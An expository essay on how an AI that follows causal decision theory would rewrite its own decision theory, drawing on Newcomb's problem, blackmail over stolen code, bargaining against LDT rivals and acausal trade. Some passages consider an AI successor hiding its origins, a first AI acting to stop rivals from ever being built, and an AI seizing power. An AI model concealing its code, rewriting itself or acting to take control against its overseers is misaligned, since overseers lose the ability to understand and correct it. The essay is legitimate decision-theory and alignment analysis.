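Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. The AI rewrites itself at 7am, and a predictor fills the boxes at 9am using a scan of the AI's code. If the predictor makes the scan at 8am, the rewrite affects what it shows, so the AI writes a successor that takes one box. If the predictor made the scan at 6am, the rewrite can't affect it, so the AI writes a successor that takes both. But a good predictor could work out from the 6am scan how the AI would rewrite itself. It would then leave the opaque box empty, and the successor would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The successor therefore behaves like an LDT agent when the correlation arose after 7am, and like a CDT agent when it arose earlier.

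A CDT agent that can't rewrite itself may end up working against its later self. In Arbital's example, before the predictor arrives, the agent pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot it if it takes the visible $1,000. If the agent later gets an unexpected chance to pay another $100 to send the assistant away, it does so, even though it believes the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. It then takes the $1,000 and finishes with $800.

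### Predictions that the rewrite can't reach

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a blackmail case in which a researcher steals the original code of a wealthy AI. The AI has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release a virus. The virus will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The researcher has only the original code, and must work out from it how the AI will rewrite itself and what the new version will do.

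An AI whose original code leads it to write in a refusal is safe, because the researcher can foresee the refusal. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's prediction as independent of anything it now does:

- If the researcher has predicted a refusal, no virus will come, and writing in a refusal gains nothing.
- If the researcher has predicted payment, the virus will come anyway, and a refusal turns a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million.

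So the AI leaves the refusal out, the researcher foresees this too, and the AI loses $100 million. If it were certain the virus was coming, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from adding the refusal. It wouldn't add the refusal before the theft either, since it can't change what its original code was. It would add it only if the thief were going to copy the code it was running after the rewrite.

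The rewrite also doesn't enable trade with partners beyond the horizon. Suppose a civilisation 40 billion light years away reasons as the AI does and would do its part of the star swap if the AI did. Nothing the AI writes into its code could cause the civilisation to do its part, so the AI writes a successor that doesn't trade with it, and the successor has no reason to change this later. But a civilisation 5 billion light years away might one day inspect the successor, so a CDT agent would write a successor that this civilisation would trust.

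How much an AI would lose by never trading beyond the horizon is as uncertain as ECL. One supporter of ECL thinks that most of the value we could create may lie in places we can't physically affect, so building an AI that could never trade there might be a catastrophic loss. A defender of CDT replied that nothing we do improves such places, because our choices don't change which mathematical facts are true. The defender accepted that this meant defecting against one's own twin, but wished to be someone who wouldn't.

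### Whether rivals could exploit the successor

In a 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, Michael Cohen gave a more than 99% chance that an aligned superintelligence following CDT would lead to a very good outcome. Such an AI would soon stop following CDT, and Cohen was willing to trust whatever it handed power to. Yudkowsky answered that an LDT agent could take nearly all the gains from any deal with a CDT agent, for example by holding out for $9.99 in the ultimatum game, and could do the same to anything the CDT agent built.

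Cohen asked why the AI couldn't make itself unexploitable before any dangerous rival existed. Yudkowsky's answer depends on what the rival can simulate:

1. An LDT rival simulates the original CDT agent and works out which successor it will build.
2. The rival decides to reject anything below $9.99 from that successor.
3. The CDT agent foresees this decision. It thinks that the decision depends on its original code, which it can't change, so it expects the rival to hold out whatever it builds.
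4. Against such a rival, a successor that settles for a cent does better than one that refuses and gets nothing. The CDT agent therefore builds a successor that settles for a cent.

This has the same structure as the stolen code case, with a bargainer in place of the blackmailer. Even a rival that doesn't exist until long after the rewrite can base its policy on the original code. If the rival looked only at the successor, the rewrite would affect how the rival behaved, so the CDT agent would build a tough bargainer. Yudkowsky's claim that all descendants inherit the weakness therefore assumes that rivals can reconstruct the original code and will act on what they find. They have a motive to do so, because a CDT agent that expects this will build a successor they can easily exploit.

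Cohen objected that "descendant" has no clear meaning. An AI's actions affect in countless ways which other agents come to exist, so a rival needs a rule for which ones to exploit. If it exploits every agent that came into existence after the first CDT agent, it exploits everyone, because some humans already follow CDT. A narrower rule might cover only agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, but then an LDT system might get one cent because its programmer, or the programmer's grandmother, once followed CDT. If the rule spares any competent agent with the right goals, the CDT agent can build such an agent.

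Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would all tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT. On this view, the rival exploits the successor because the successor will accept a cent, and it doesn't need to know the successor's ancestry. A rival that punished agents only for their ancestry would fail the fairness test described on Arbital, which lets payoffs depend on how an agent is disposed to behave but not on its kind of code.

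Cohen still thought Son-of-CDT "could be literally anything", because the best successor depends on who else is around. If a CDT agent expected someone to reward agents that always choose the first option in alphabetical order, it might turn itself into one. So the description of a successor that follows LDT after 7am holds only where others respond to its behaviour and not to the kind of program it is. But this flexibility doesn't protect the CDT agent from a rival who has studied its original code, because the agent will still regard that rival's policy as fixed.

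Cohen also argued that a first AI with no limits on its power would prevent anyone from ever building a rival. Even a more limited AI, he argued, counts as a success only if it can do this, and once it can, a better decision theory adds nothing. This argument may cover rivals from Earth, but it doesn't cover civilisations already spreading through space, which the AI may meet but can't prevent, or those it will never meet.

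The two men disagreed less about the first AI than their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky thought it should do a limited job that stops others from destroying the world, and that CDT might be good enough for that. The AI would have to think only about things close to it in space, time and probability. It would also have to lack superhuman ability in most areas and be unable to rewrite itself freely. He objected to using CDT for ambitious projects, in which an AI would decide what to do with the whole future. He also thought that the builders of a simple CDT system should understand LDT anyway, just as he would have more trust in a programmer's choice of a simple sorting method if the programmer also understood the complicated one.

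Linda Linsefors pointed out that the rival has to learn the successor's history somehow. A successor that hid its origins, or at least left the rival unsure of them, could escape exploitation with the right changes to its code. Suppose the rival makes the offer and thinks its partner will accept one cent with probability c. Otherwise, the partner accepts $5 and always rejects a cent. Offering a cent earns the rival $9.99 × c on average, while offering $5 leaves it with $5, so it prefers to offer $5 unless c is above about 50%.

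The disguise works less well if the other agents are lenient. Under Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, they would accept an offer of one cent about half the time, so a rival would average $4.97 by making them that offer. The rival would then make low offers to everyone if c was above just 0.7%. Hiding may also be hard for an AI if its developers, or anyone who has stolen its original code, can read that code.

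### Whether different starting points lead to the same theory

The AI's starting theory would matter much less if all intelligent agents ended up with the same one. Some people doubt that they would, and compare decision theories to values. Greater intelligence doesn't make an agent that values paperclips value gardens instead, and it may not change the agent's decision theory either. Their main evidence is that CDT and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agents.

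EDT agents have reasons to rewrite themselves. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an EDT agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly what the agent will do. The researcher sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

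Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. An agent that pays whenever it gets the message loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that always refuses. An EDT agent that could rewrite itself before the researcher made the prediction would therefore make itself refuse, which a CDT agent would do without a rewrite.

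An EDT agent's successor is limited by what the agent knew at the time of the rewrite, rather than by when correlations arose. The table compares the two successors with an LDT agent, assuming the rewrite happens at 7am.

| Situation | CDT agent's successor | EDT agent's successor | LDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made at 8am | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Copy made at 6am | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
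| Predictor scanned the code at 6am, box still closed | takes both boxes | takes one box | takes one box |
| Same scan, but the agent saw the million before 7am | takes both boxes | takes both boxes | takes one box |
| Similar civilisation beyond the horizon | never helps | helps if the correlation is strong enough | probably the same |

Others compare decision theories to prior beliefs, the beliefs that someone holds before seeing any evidence. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that a coin has two heads, Ben thinks 90%, and Carl is certain that it doesn't. After ten heads in a row, Ann is 99% sure that it does and Ben is even surer, but no number of heads will change Carl's mind. Beliefs thus converge within each class of people who started with the same possibilities open. A supporter of this view guesses that nearly all real minds will have decision theories in the same class, but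 is not confident and says that nobody has studied the question.

A pure CDT agent seems to be like Carl. It already agrees that people who take one box end up richer, so meeting more rich one-boxers won't teach it anything. It gives no weight to the idea that its choice matters beyond its physical effects, and no observation would be evidence against this. So even if the comparison with prior beliefs is right, an AI that starts with pure CDT could get stuck.

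An AI that gave even a little credence to EDT could build a successor that trades beyond the horizon if it weighed theories by how much is at stake under each, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend for people. Today's language models are probably closer to this mixed case than to pure CDT. They have learned the arguments for every theory from human writing, and Kimi's stated opinions shifted towards CDT after a modest amount of training. The outcome may then depend on which theories an AI can take seriously after training, and on whether it rewrites itself before or after thinking them through.

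Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues against dismissing worries about acausal trade and conflict between AIs on the grounds that every superintelligence will become updateless, whatever it started as. A completely updateless agent would have to settle its policy for all time using the beliefs it held at one moment. Real minds seem closer to bundles of habits that evolution or training happened to favour, and it isn't obvious that either process would produce such an agent. Agents that locked in different early beliefs might also coordinate badly.

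### Leaving the philosophy to the AI

So far the AI has chosen a successor by the standards of the theory it already follows. It could instead try to work out which theory is right, as a philosopher would, and adopt that one. In 2012 Yudkowsky doubted that this would work. He argued that a philosophical problem is hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, and that people who did know would probably need little computing power to find the answer. He compared relying on an AI for this to announcing a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time.

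Wei Dai takes a more favourable view. In 2019 he argued that any decision theory people devise may have flaws that other agents can exploit, so it would be better to put superhuman amounts of computing power into philosophy before relying on a particular theory. Ideally, in his view, the first AI would solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy.

But Wei Dai also sees a serious risk that the AI would do the philosophy badly. He worries less that it would choose CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake. For example, it might simulate another agent for too long before deciding what to do, which would give that agent a reason to commit to accepting only deals in its own favour. It might also fail to solve the problem of commitment races. Such mistakes would be hard to catch, because an AI could make them and still give textbook answers about Newcomb's problem.

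MIRI's stated reason for studying decision theory is different. Rob Bensinger writes in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI's researchers saw puzzles about coordination, updatelessness and counterfactuals as signs that people don't yet understand good reasoning. They weren't trying to make sure that AI systems would follow a decision theory. Bensinger accepts that someone might build a machine that reasons about probabilities without knowing probability theory, as evolution did with humans. But he argues that they couldn't tell in advance which designs were promising or safe, or find the root cause when something went wrong.

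Bensinger also quotes Soares, who describes an AI as a search for the action that makes the universe best. To run the search, the AI has to work out how good the universe would be if it took each action. CDT and LDT agents work this out differently, so they take opposite actions in the twin dilemma even when they have the same goal and the same facts. Decision theory is meant to tell a designer which method to use.

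Soares and Fallenstein's paper had gone further, concluding that AI builders must make sure a system decides by satisfactory standards, because a self-modifying CDT agent won't arrive at them. That sounds much more like a plan to install the right theory. Bensinger's reason doesn't depend on the argument about Son-of-CDT, and would hold even if Cohen were right that a CDT agent would do perfectly well.

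### Solving, avoiding or postponing the question

One policy is to solve decision theory before building advanced AI. Builders could do this without settling which choices are rational. A philosopher who thinks it rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can still want to build AIs that take one, because building them would cause future predictors to fill the box. But this agreement has the same limit as the AI's rewrite of itself. A programmer who follows CDT would ignore correlations that exist before the AI does, including those with civilisations beyond the horizon, while a programmer who follows LDT would take them into account.

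The greater difficulty is that no finished theory exists to install. FDT still lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output. Critics also doubt that the problem is urgent, because an AI that seizes power is a more direct danger than one that bargains badly with distant strangers, and progress in decision theory does little to prevent a takeover. They also argue that if people can trust an AI's other decisions, they can trust its decision about what to become. One answer is that people would then have to predict the behaviour of a successor they understand much less well than the AI they built.

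Another policy is to keep early AIs from thinking about these questions. Finnveden suggests this might be good until both they and we are more competent. He worries that they could make unwise commitments or learn too much too early, since an EDT agent loses influence over whatever it finds out. Yudkowsky's limited first AI would avoid these questions by design. The strongest models already answer nearly all of DTBench's capability questions correctly, so it is too late to keep AIs ignorant of the subject. Developers could still try to stop them from simulating other bargainers, making binding commitments or changing how they make decisions.

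The remaining policy is to leave the decision to people who have had longer to think. Finnveden is inclined to defer most questions about ECL, and thinks a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation is the best preparation. AIs could help with the research and avoid actions that make sense only under a decision theory that people might reject on reflection. Someone who compared decision theories to values suggested this role for AIs, but had no view on whether it would work better for decision theories than it does for values.

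Postponing the choice of a new decision theory does harm if the AI will eventually make it by CDT's standards, because the new theory will ignore correlations that arose before the rewrite. Every scan, copy or theft in the meantime adds another such correlation. If the AI rewrote itself on its first day, a blackmailer could exploit only code stolen that day, but if it waited ten years, code stolen at any time in those years would be useful. Waiting loses less if people choose the new theory themselves and include correlations that arose before the change. This requires that the AI not rewrite its own decision theory while they are still deciding.
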